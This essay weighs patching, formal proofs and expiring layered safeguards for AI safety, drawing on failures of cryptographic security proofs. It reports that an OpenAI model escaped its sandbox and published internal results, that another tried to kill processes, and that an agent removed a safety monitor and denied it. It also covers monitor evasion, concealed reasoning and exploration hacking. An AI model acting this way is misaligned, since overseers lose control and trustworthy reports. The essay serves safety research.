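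OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full round of finding and repairing failures. OpenAI had built a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods, and allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment, then published results that it had instructions to share only internally.

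OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can add up to something forbidden even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

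Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misses low in severity. In one, the model tried to shut down every process it could on the machine it was using and failed because the command timed out. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the first few weeks after it restored access.

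This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI reduced the failures it had already seen. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because the reruns used situations where the model had already gone wrong. The episode also supports the patching position because a proof covers only what its specification includes, and OpenAI's testers had not thought to look for this behaviour until they saw it in the model.

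### Replacing the rulebook

Patching also requires some agreement on what counts as failure. Großmann warns that if developers call every bad outcome misalignment after the event, they can use the word to explain any failure and nobody can test for it. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People would reasonably have considered it aligned, and harm that transformers did decades later would not prove them wrong. Developers should therefore decide beforehand what they intend.

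OpenAI wrote its Model Spec in ordinary English, and no program could check a model against it the way a proof checker checks a proof. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a "formal framework for model behavior", but "formal" here means only that it is official.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. An earlier edition had a section on formatting and another on conversational tone, which OpenAI summed up as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company has retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants models to adapt their style to what people prefer. OpenAI arranged the rest of the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

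OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. It hopes models will learn the values behind the rules and apply them to unfamiliar cases. The patching alternative would be for developers to write another rule each time such a case came up. OpenAI is exploring training methods for its approach but has not yet published the results, and it admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

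OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec is a modest example of replacement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. They have the same absolute prohibitions and essentially the same order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users. Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI removed the sections "love humanity" and "be curious" as if they were matters of style. OpenAI mostly retired guidance on style, where failures do the least harm. It announced the change on the day it made it, whereas NIST sets dates for retiring algorithms in advance.

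The new approach may also make failures harder to spot, because whether a model acted with care is a matter of opinion, while a tester can see at a glance whether it used bullet points.

### What patching needs in order to work

Developers can repair only the failures they notice. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a week before the new Spec came out that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI noticed that failure, but repairs can make others harder to notice. Großmann notes that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can encourage the model to conceal misbehaviour. Developers would then see fewer failures and might think they had fixed the model.

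Continual patching also requires that people survive the failures. Iterative deployment works best if dangerous models fail in smaller ways first, so OpenAI's case depends heavily on its belief that progress will be gradual. The company concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that the worst outcomes include "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It may one day keep a risky model in a secure setting or give it only to trusted users. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should not build it until they know how to prevent that.

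Finally, developers have to make repairs quickly enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers find a new exploit every ten days and developers take four days to notice and close each one. On average, 0.4 exploits are open at any moment. If AI helps attackers find one every day, the average rises to four, and developers would have to close each exploit in about ten hours to bring it back to 0.4. In a worse emergency they could switch the model off, as OpenAI did when it paused internal access. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can't do this, because anyone with a copy can keep running the faulty version.

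## The case for combining proofs with layers that have an expiry date

The mixed position aims to use proofs to reduce the number of failures that developers have to repair, and to plan replacements early so that fewer repairs are rushed.

Nobody can write an exact specification of "do what the owners would want" for the agent that looks after a company's servers overnight. But "the agent can never change or delete a file in the log directory" is exact, and a verified operating system could enforce it. That rule protects the logs whatever goals the agent learned in training. It doesn't limit the agent's other powers, such as changing passwords, so the company also needs backups and a monitor that reads the agent's commands. Nobody can prove that the monitor will catch everything, and a more capable agent may learn to get past it.

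### Repairing the proof

Böhme thinks that a successful attack on a verified system should lead to a better proof. The idea comes from Lakatos, whose main example was Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A well-known proof of the formula starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube because its surface is in two separate pieces. The counterexample shows which step of the proof fails, and mathematicians can make that step a condition of the theorem.

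*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes a procedure for revising software proofs when attacks succeed. Engineers verify a program, then attack the real system it runs on. If an attack works, they change the proof's assumptions, its list of required properties or its logic until the unchanged program fails verification. They fix the program only after it fails, then verify it again and go back to attacking it. An ordinary patch would fix the program without revising the proof, so the next proof could miss the same kind of attack.

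In the example of the car following a van, the verifier approved a 30-metre gap by assuming a braking rate that the car couldn't reach in the rain. If the engineers assume the weaker braking of a wet road instead, the old gap fails verification, but worn tyres or spilled oil could still cause the same crash on a dry day. Böhme advises dealing with the most general version of a failure, which here would mean making the assumed braking rate depend on measured grip.

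Böhme's main example is seL4, an operating system core. In 2013 researchers proved that it keeps one program's secrets from another. Four years later, an attack called Spectre bypassed the guarantee. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. They discard wrong guesses, but small differences in timing remain, and an attacker can use them to work out a secret. To restore the guarantee, engineers would have to add a requirement that running time never depends on secrets. Stating that requirement exactly is hard, because Spectre, a related attack called Meltdown and the optimisations in future chips each need different rules.

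A proof also gives a red team a list of assumptions to attack, which someone testing an ordinary chatbot doesn't have. Böhme cites work by Bognar and colleagues on two security architectures that other researchers had proved secure. Bognar's team identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and found a way to exploit every one.

In 1979 the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected to proofs about programs. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many colleagues have read and challenged its proof, and that nobody does this for proofs about software. Böhme answers that attackers can take the place of those readers. This is a good answer for software that people have a reason to attack. For other software, a lack of successful attacks may only mean that nobody has tried, which is why Böhme recommends paying people to find flaws.

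The procedure works only where there is a formal model to repair, and most of what a language model does has no formal model. Developers have to rely on safeguards they expect to replace for the behavior that the procedure can't cover.

### Replacing parts of a running system

*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025, updated June 2026) describes how organisations can prepare to replace their cryptography. An organisation starts with an inventory of the algorithms and key lengths it uses, including those inside purchased products and chips. It then ranks them by how much damage a failure would do. Without the inventory, it could announce that it had replaced an algorithm while a forgotten device still used it.

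The next requirement is modular design. An email program, for example, should use a separate library to encrypt messages, so that engineers can change the library without touching the program. An administrator can also set rules in one place, such as one that blocks new encryption with Triple DES, an old cipher, but still allows old files to be decrypted. Chips are harder to change, so their designers may have to choose the most conservative algorithm at the start. If nobody can safely alter an old system, an organisation can put a gateway in front of it to do the modern encryption.

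When two computers connect, they also need to agree on an algorithm, so they compare what each supports and pick the best option they share. This lets people upgrade at different times, but it makes a downgrade attack possible. Suppose a browser offers a strong cipher and a broken one. If an attacker on the network deletes the strong one from the message, the server receives only the broken one, and both sides use it. To prevent this, the two computers must verify that nobody has altered the negotiation, using a method at least as strong as any cipher they might choose. Removing the broken cipher altogether also helps. Barker and colleagues warn that agility adds complexity, which gives attackers more to exploit.

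An AI company could create the same weakness by keeping an old monitor for times when the new one is overloaded. An attacker would then only need to overload the new one. An agent that can edit its own configuration might switch to the old monitor itself, and OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor. The rule that the agent must never run with a monitor older than a certain version is a good candidate for proof, because the rule is exact and the program that enforces it can be small.

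### Methods that hold if either part holds

While cryptographers move to algorithms that resist quantum computers, many protocols use an old method alongside a new one. A common pair is elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, which a large quantum computer would break, and ML-KEM, a newer standard that researchers have had less time to attack. Each method gives the two communicating computers a shared secret, and the computers combine the two secrets into one key.

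Suppose the secrets are 1011 and 0110. The computers compare them digit by digit and write 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere, which gives the key 1101. An attacker who has broken the first method knows 1011, but each of the 16 possible values of the other secret would give a different key, so the attacker knows nothing about the key. Real protocols use much longer secrets and combine them with a hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly. If the combination is sound, the key stays secret as long as at least one of the methods is unbroken. According to Barker and colleagues, analysing a hybrid can be harder than analysing either of its parts, and organisations may face a second transition when they drop the older method.

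A cryptographic hybrid stays secure as long as at least one of its parts is unbroken, and it would be very useful if alignment methods combined this way. Training a model with two methods in turn doesn't achieve this, because both change the same weights and the second can undo the effects of the first. Two filters come closer if both must approve an answer before a user sees it. A harmful answer then gets out only when both miss it, so the pair blocks at least as many harmful answers as the better filter alone. But by the standards of cryptography, a filter that misses one attack in ten is already broken, so combining two such filters doesn't provide the security of a hybrid.

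Training combined with a proven restriction may be the closest match. The overnight agent deletes the logs only if its training has left it willing to and the access rule also fails. The two safeguards depend on quite different assumptions, one about the agent's aims and the other about software and hardware.

One problem is that the access rule protects only the logs, so training is the only defence against other harms, such as bad advice to the company's staff. The two layers' failures may also be connected. Breaking elliptic curves does not help an attacker break ML-KEM, but if training fails and the agent wants to delete the logs, it has a reason to look for holes in the access rule. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a weakness in its own closed environment. Alignment methods can therefore combine somewhat like a cryptographic hybrid against one precisely stated harm,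 but it is hard to think of a pair that does so for alignment as a whole.

### The arithmetic of layers

In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers of protection it planned to put around models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. It would control who had access, filter prompts and answers in real time, examine answers more slowly afterwards, and detect and patch new jailbreaks.

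How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. But suppose 5% of attacks exploit a flaw that all three share, such as an obscure language that none of them handles well. Those attacks always get through. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it also misses about 5.3% of the other attacks. If those other misses are independent, all three layers rarely miss the same attack, and the total is just over 5%, about 50 times the figure for fully independent layers.

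| Invented arrangement | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three layers that fail independently | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a shared flaw | 5.01% |
| The same three, and a fourth with the same flaw | 5.00% |
| The same three, and a fourth without the flaw that misses half of all attacks | 2.5% |

A fourth layer with the same flaw as the first three catches 90% of attacks when tested alone, but stops almost none that the others miss. A much cruder layer that works differently halves the number of attacks that succeed.

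To find a shared flaw, developers have to send the same attacks through all the layers, because each layer tested separately will still miss 10%. Out of 1,000 attacks, about one should get through if the layers are independent, but about 50 will if they share this flaw. The 5% figure holds only if attackers don't know about the flaw. Once someone publishes it, every attacker can use it, and nearly all attacks may succeed until the developer repairs it.

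Layers also cost something in false alarms. If each one blocks 2% of harmless requests, three of them could block as many as 6%.

### A safety case that uses proofs and experiments

A developer who relies on several kinds of evidence needs to show how they fit together, which is the purpose of a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The risk is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends out a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre.

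The company trains the agent through debates between two AI systems. A "prover" breaks an answer into smaller claims, and an "estimator" judges how likely each one is to be true. A model that imitates human judges settles the debate, and training rewards the two systems accordingly. The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the two systems close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by playing differently.
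2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Training continues while the company uses the agent, which keeps the error rate low.
4. The company's precautions mean that this many errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues call this an asymptotic guarantee, an argument that a system which does well enough in training must be approximately aligned. Part of the argument could be a theorem. They want a proof that the debate gives almost the same answers as a process that would take far too long to run because it examines every possible argument and counterargument. But no theorem can show that human judges are free of systematic bias, so the company would need to check this with trial debates on questions with known answers.

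The sketch also lists defeaters, possible facts that would undermine a claim. One is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out reliably and call it a major gap.

Whether the company can tolerate some errors also depends on how they are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage needs ten bad actions in one run. Each run then has one bad action on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that took ten bad actions in one of every ten runs, and none in the rest, would have the same average, and the chance of sabotage in a given run could be as high as one in ten. The company resets the datacentre to make such coordination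 harder, but copies of the same model might make matching choices without communicating.

For this reason the sketch covers only low-stakes uses, where a few bad decisions do little damage. If one decision can cost the company at most £1,000 and it retrains the agent every 100 decisions, it can lose at most £100,000 between retrainings. The argument does not hold for an agent that could do irreparable harm in a single action.

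Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. In experiments, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not reliably otherwise. Buhl and colleagues hope that a company could combine the argument with independent evidence, such as studies of the model's internal workings, and make a decent case even if each part is flawed. Combining evidence helps less when the parts share a flaw. For example, if the model can recognise tests, several kinds of test result may mislead in the same way.

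### A retirement plan for one method

A developer could decide in advance what to do if any of the defeaters in a safety case turns out to be true. Suppose the company that runs the overnight agent uses a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning for signs of sabotage. A retirement plan for the monitor might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Invented entry for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The agent can't carry out a complicated sabotage without writing its plan in a form the monitor can understand. |
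| Observation that ends its use | The agent completes a test sabotage without writing any reasoning, or tests no longer support a miss rate below 1%. |
| Review date | Before each new model goes into service, and at least every three months. |
| Successor | A monitor that checks the agent's actions, which already runs alongside. If it isn't ready, a person approves every command. |

The company needs enough tests to notice when the monitor is failing. To be reasonably confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of sabotage attempts, the company would have to plant about 300 attempts and see the monitor catch them all. A monitor that misses 1% would still have about a 5% chance of doing that. The planted attempts must also resemble what the agent would really do, which is harder to establish.

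NIST's stages of retirement fit this case fairly well. If the agent becomes able to do parts of the sabotage without writing out its reasoning, the company could mark the monitor as deprecated, and a named manager would have to accept the risk of using it. Once the agent can do all of the sabotage that way, the company would disallow relying on the monitor to leave the agent unattended. It could still use the monitor to search old records, which is similar to NIST's legacy use.

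Expiry dates are harder to choose here than in cryptography, where strength is measured in bits. Breaking a scheme with 112 bits of security takes about 2¹¹² steps. If attackers' computing power doubles every two years, they gain one bit every two years, and the scheme's maintainers can plan for that. Barker and colleagues write that cryptographic algorithms rarely fail without warning. A monitor has no comparable unit, and the assumption behind it could fail on the day a new model arrives. Model releases should therefore be the main trigger for review, with a fixed date as a backstop.

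### What developers' frameworks already include

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 12 AI companies, including Anthropic, that publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These frameworks already contain several parts of a retirement plan.

Reviews are the best-developed part of this approach. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining its safeguards, how well they work and any notable changes. Google DeepMind (2025) reviews a model's safety case before general release and keeps updating the case and the safeguards afterwards.

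The frameworks also list observations that call for action, but most are about what a model can do. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for AI that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and it recommends much stronger safeguards beyond that point. A retirement plan also needs observations about whether the safeguard still works. A monitor might stop working long before the model reached such a threshold, perhaps because a change in training had made the model's reasoning harder to read.

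Anthropic states some of its assumptions in its policy. It acknowledges, for example, that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which would weaken any argument that relies on those tests. But the main text of the policy doesn't give an end date or name a successor for any single safeguard. Anthropic instead promises to keep certain protections at least as strong as they are now, whatever methods it uses. Engineers can therefore choose a better method, but the promise doesn't ensure that they will have one ready.

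The dates in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are mainly target dates for building things. As of May 2026, Anthropic aimed to have automated investigations of attacks by January 2027, and it was exploring "provable inference" as part of its long-term security research.

OpenAI's experience shows why the observations should come with a plan. Its *Preparedness Framework* set out the safeguards the company expected to need and how it would check them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that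 OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Pausing was sensible, but OpenAI had to design replacements after its old safeguards had failed.

### When temporary measures stay

Critics can object that a safeguard with an expiry date will stay in use after that date. In cryptography, for example, Triple DES was introduced in 1999 as a temporary solution and remained permitted until 2024. Barker and colleagues explain that administrators hesitate to switch off an old algorithm because somebody may still need it to connect.

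Unlike cryptographers, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the monitor without waiting for customers to upgrade. But cryptographers usually have a new algorithm ready before they retire the old one, while an AI developer may have no better monitor to switch to. In that case, the plan must replace the monitor with a restriction, such as requiring human approval for every command. That will be unpopular if the agent is making money, so the developer will be tempted to keep the old monitor and call the problem minor.

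One remedy is to make expiry automatic. A website's security certificate has an end date, after which browsers stop trusting it, so nobody has to make the unpleasant decision to withdraw it. Similarly, a company's permission to run the agent unattended could lapse on the review date unless someone showed that the monitor's assumption still held. If nobody did, the company would lose money, but other people would not be left exposed to an agent whose monitor might no longer be reliable.

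The company could still move the date. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that its staff wouldn't have to rush. In May 2026 it moved one roadmap target from May to September and decided not to set a new goal on data retention. It published its reasons each time, and they may well have been good. GovAI argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow, which is a reason to set only a few dates that the company intends to keep.

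It would help if someone other than the developer controlled the retirement dates. NIST sets them for federal agencies, so an agency can't rewrite an inconvenient one. AI developers still make most decisions about safeguards internally. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's April 2026 framework, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. For a retirement date to bind an AI developer in the same way, a regulator or an independent assessor would need the power to refuse an extension.

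## What security proofs in cryptography have and have not guaranteed

Both the proofs position and the mixed position assume that a proof still provides some assurance when skilled attackers target the real system. Cryptographers have been testing that assumption since Rabin's scheme of 1979. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued in a long series of papers that the results are worse than their colleagues admit. Koblitz co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography and Menezes helped design a widely used protocol, so neither is hostile to mathematics.

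In 2004 Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has "limited relevance" to cryptography. Their *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) reviews fifteen years of such criticism and sorts the failures by the step at which they occur: describing the protocol exactly, defining the attacker, stating the assumptions, writing the proof, or telling users how much assurance the theorem provides. Cryptographers have made serious mistakes at every step.

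### A protocol that differed from its proof

When a phone pairs with a car over Bluetooth, the two devices use elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman to agree on a secret key by radio, where anybody nearby can listen or interfere. An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with a rule for adding two points to get another. The curve and a starting point P are public. The phone picks a secret number s, adds s copies of P together, and sends the result, sP. The car picks its own secret number t and sends tP. Both can now compute stP, and they use its x-coordinate as the key. A listener sees sP and tP but has no quick way to work back to s or t.

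An attacker who can alter messages might still intercept the exchange and agree on one key with the phone and another with the car. To prevent this, each device computes and displays a six-digit number based on the points and two fresh random numbers. The owner presses OK if the numbers match. Lindell's 2009 paper *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* gave a "rigorous proof" that this method is secure, under appropriate assumptions about the cryptographic functions involved.

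Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke the pairing protocol in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*. They noticed that the six-digit number depends only on the points' x-coordinates, so an attacker can change both y-coordinates to zero in transit and the displays will still match.

Zero is a useful choice because of how the addition rule works. Suppose the curve is y² = x³ − 3x + 22, in ordinary numbers rather than the enormous finite system that Bluetooth uses, and the phone sends the point (−3, 2). The attacker changes it to (−3, 0), which is not on that curve but is on y² = x³ − 3x + 18. The addition rule never uses the last number in the equation, so the car's calculation still works. On the new curve, adding (−3, 0) to itself gives the "point at infinity", which behaves like zero. If the car's secret t is even, the t copies of the point cancel in pairs and the car gets zero. If t is odd,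 one copy is left over and the car gets (−3, 0).

The attacker does the same to the car's point. Both secrets are even with probability ½ × ½ = 25%, in which case both devices compute the same key, zero, which the attacker knows. Otherwise the pairing fails. In a version that takes more work, the attacker works out the phone's key from its next message, guesses which of two possible keys the car has, and relays everything between the two devices. This succeeds half the time, while Bluetooth's designers had aimed to limit an attacker's chance of success to one in a million.

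Lindell's theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover the real devices, which computed the six-digit number from only half of each point. As Koblitz and Menezes explain, the theorem treats the points as elements of an abstract group, which have no coordinates, so the number in the proof depends on each whole point. An attacker who altered a point in that version would go unnoticed only if two different calculations gave the same six digits, which is the source of the one-in-a-million figure.

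Earlier patches hadn't helped much either. A 2008 patent had described a related attack that sends bogus points to extract a device's private key a little at a time. The Bluetooth specification then offered three countermeasures and told manufacturers they "should" adopt one. Most chose to change their private keys often, which does nothing against Biham and Neumann's attack. Rejecting points with y = 0 would not be enough, because a variant using other points still works 25% of the time. Biham and Neumann recommend that each device check that the point it receives lies on the curve, which was one of the three original options.

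Bluetooth has several pairing modes, and Fischlin and Sanina point out in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* that earlier proofs often covered only one at a time. In the "method confusion" attack, one device displays a six-digit number for comparison while the other waits for a passkey, and the owner types the number into the second device. A proof that covers only one of these modes does not rule out this attack.

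Menezes and others designed MQV, a key-agreement protocol that the US National Security Agency had chosen for protecting government information. Krawczyk (2005), in *HMQV*, showed that MQV failed in a standard model of attack and proposed a variant, HMQV, with a security proof. The proof didn't seem to need MQV's check that received values belong to the right group, so Krawczyk left the check out, which made HMQV faster.

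MQV's designers had included it to stop a known attack. Suppose Alice's secret is 52 and an attacker sends her a value whose multiples repeat after five steps. Her result then depends only on the remainder when 52 is divided by 5, which is 2, and the attacker can find it by trying five possibilities. Values that repeat after 7 and 11 steps reveal the remainders 3 and 8. Only one number below 5 × 7 × 11 = 385 has all three remainders, so the attacker learns that the secret is 52. The same attack works on real secrets, which are far larger, but it needs more values.

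*Another look at HMQV* (Menezes, 2005) presented attacks that recovered a victim's long-term private key and identified errors in the proof. Three weeks after posting the original paper, Krawczyk added a note accepting that the protocol needed the check in places. He rejected some of Menezes's other claims, however, and maintained that HMQV was still provably secure and better than MQV. Menezes thought the repaired version had lost its speed advantage, while Krawczyk thought it was at least as fast as MQV.

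### Attackers the definition leaves out

The standard definition of a secure signature, from Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, requires that nobody can forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. In the 1980s that seemed to cover everything, but online lotteries later needed a guarantee that the definition did not include.

Suppose Alice signs her lottery number, wins, and claims the prize by showing a registered public key that matches the signature. Bob can cheat her if he can make his own key that matches the same signature. In a scheme by Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin, the public key is a pair (n, t). A signature s is valid if sʰ leaves remainder t when divided by n, where h is a hash of the message. Take n = 77, t = 2 and h = 7. Alice, who knows the factors of 77, computes the signature 30, and 30⁷ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 77. Bob picks 253, finds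 that 30⁷ leaves remainder 189 when divided by 253, and registers (253, 189) as his key. Alice's signature is now valid under his key too.

Bob hasn't forged anything, so the security proof still holds. Koblitz and Menezes point out that the designers built this scheme to avoid an idealised assumption about hash functions. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent, whose proof needs that assumption, resist Bob's trick. In 2015 researchers found a similar weakness in a real protocol, a draft for Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. The flaw would have let an attacker obtain a certificate for any site, but the developers fixed it before launch.

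Proofs and attacks alternated for years in research on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that TLS securely combined encryption with a tag that detects tampering, and said that current implementations were safe. The proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a whole number of blocks. Two years later Canvel and colleagues used the padding to recover text. Each time they altered a captured message and sent it to the server, they learned a little of the text from how long the server took to reject it. The server responded faster when the padding was wrong than when the padding was right but the tag was wrong.

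In 2006, TLS 1.1 reduced the time difference to a level that seemed too small to measure. In 2011, Paterson and colleagues proved the new version secure, but warned that they had assumed attackers couldn't tell one kind of failure from another. In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson measured the remaining difference and used it to recover text again. TLS 1.3 dropped the encryption mode in 2018. This is roughly the cycle Böhme recommends, in which each attack leads to a better model. It lasted 17 years in one of the most closely studied protocols.

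### Assumptions with little behind them

Mathematicians have tried to factor large numbers for centuries, but many newer schemes depend on problems that their designers invented for the purpose. Koblitz and Menezes list eleven cases in which the assumption that such a problem is hard turned out to be false or much weaker than its users had thought. The designers of one encryption scheme chose two sets of parameters that they expected to give at least 80 bits of security, but Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private keys in 5 minutes for one set and 30 minutes for the other.

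MIRI cites a faulty 2007 proof for a signature scheme by Boldyreva and colleagues. The scheme was meant to let several routers sign messages in turn and produce a single short signature, however many routers took part. Its security depended on a new problem being hard. The designers offered a proof that any method that ignores the internal structure of the group would take exponentially long to solve it, but the proof was wrong and the problem turned out to be easy. (Koblitz and Menezes first called this scheme "ordered multisignatures", which is a different construction from the same paper, and later corrected themselves.)

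Other researchers have little reason to test a new assumption before people rely on it. Somebody might spend a year solving the problem assumed to be hard. If the scheme itself survives, its designers can publish another proof from a slightly different assumption, and the year's work no longer matters to anyone.

### Errors in the proof itself

OCB2 encrypts messages and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect changes. Its designer published it with a proof in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. According to *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018), people widely believed it was secure because of the proofs. Inoue and Minematsu noticed a small gap in the proof while rereading it for educational purposes. They also thought the scheme was sound and tried to close the gap, but after several attempts they found a way to forge messages.

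OCB2 scrambles each block of a message with a component that has two versions. Both add a secret mask to the block before encrypting it, and the fuller version adds the mask again afterwards. The theorem about this component holds only if nobody uses both versions with the same mask. OCB2 uses the lighter version for the last block of a message and the fuller one for the earlier blocks, which appears to meet this condition, but an attacker can violate it by using a genuine two-block message to build a one-block forgery. The receiver treats the forgery's only block as the last, and so applies the lighter version with a mask that the sender had used with the fuller one. If the forgery is chosen carefully, the unknown mask cancels out, and the attacker can calculate a valid tag from a single message whose contents are mostly known.

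Within three weeks of the first report, other researchers had worked out how to read whole messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combined the results and proposed repairs with new proofs, and ISO began to remove OCB2 from its standards. The attacks don't work on the related schemes OCB1 and OCB3. The theorem about the component was correct, but it had been applied where its condition didn't hold, and nobody had noticed for 14 years.

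Koblitz and Menezes list ten important schemes whose published proofs contained errors. Seven of these proofs appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. Koblitz and Menezes blame the way cryptographers publish. Authors write to meet conference deadlines and put their proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read, and new papers on the main cryptography archive rose from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018.

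Many of the errors did less damage than the one in OCB2. Of the flawed proofs that Mridul Nandi and coauthors found, some could be fully repaired and others still held with weaker bounds, although one scheme had to be withdrawn.

### How much a correct proof guarantees

Even a correct proof from a good assumption may guarantee little. Let ε be the chance that someone with a given amount of computing power solves the hard problem. A typical reduction shows that

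attacker's success ≤ L × ε,

where L is the loss in the reduction. For Rabin's scheme, L is about 2. Now suppose that the hard problem offers 128 bits of security, so that ε is 2⁻¹²⁸, and that L is 2⁴⁰. The bound becomes 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, and the proof guarantees only 88 bits. Computers that perform 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 11 trillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps, but only about ten years for 2⁸⁸.

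The loss often comes from guessing. In a basic signature scheme called full domain hash, the signer hashes the message and applies a secret operation to the result. The proof turns any successful forger into a method for solving the hard problem. The method hides the problem in one of the hash values the forger requests, which requires guessing which value the forger will use. If the forger requests 2⁴⁰ hash values, the guess is right only once in 2⁴⁰ tries, so L is 2⁴⁰.

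Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a better proof for the RSA version, whose loss depends on how many signatures the forger has seen. If the forger has seen about a million, or 2²⁰, the guarantee rises from 88 bits to 108 with no change to the scheme. A large loss may therefore reflect a clumsy proof rather than a weak design. Designers who want a guarantee despite the loss can use a harder problem, here one with 168 bits of security, and accept larger keys and slower software. Koblitz and Menezes complain that standards bodies generally ignore the loss when they recommend key sizes.

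Sometimes a scheme really does lack the bits of security that its proof fails to guarantee. MQDSS, a candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant signatures, had a proof of security in general terms, but its designers chose key sizes from the best known attacks on the underlying problem, aiming for 128 bits of security. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in about 2⁹⁵ steps.

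Some people misread a theorem about a generator that produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo n, much as Rabin's scheme does once. The theorem shows that for large enough n, one can safely take roughly log log n bits from each squaring. For a 768-bit n, the logarithm to base 2 is about 768, and the logarithm of that is about 9.6, so they concluded that nine bits were safe. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and it omits constants that matter at any real size. When Koblitz and Menezes put 768 bits into a version with the constants included, the limit on the attacker's running time came out as a huge negative number, so the guarantee covered no real attacker.

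### One attacker and many users

The classic definitions also consider a single user. Suppose an attacker has a chance ε of breaking any one person's encryption, and n people use the same system. The chance of breaking at least one person's encryption is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about nε when nε is small. If ε is one in a billion and there are a million users, that chance is about one in a thousand. The company that runs the system has to worry about this combined risk, even if each user's own risk is acceptably small.

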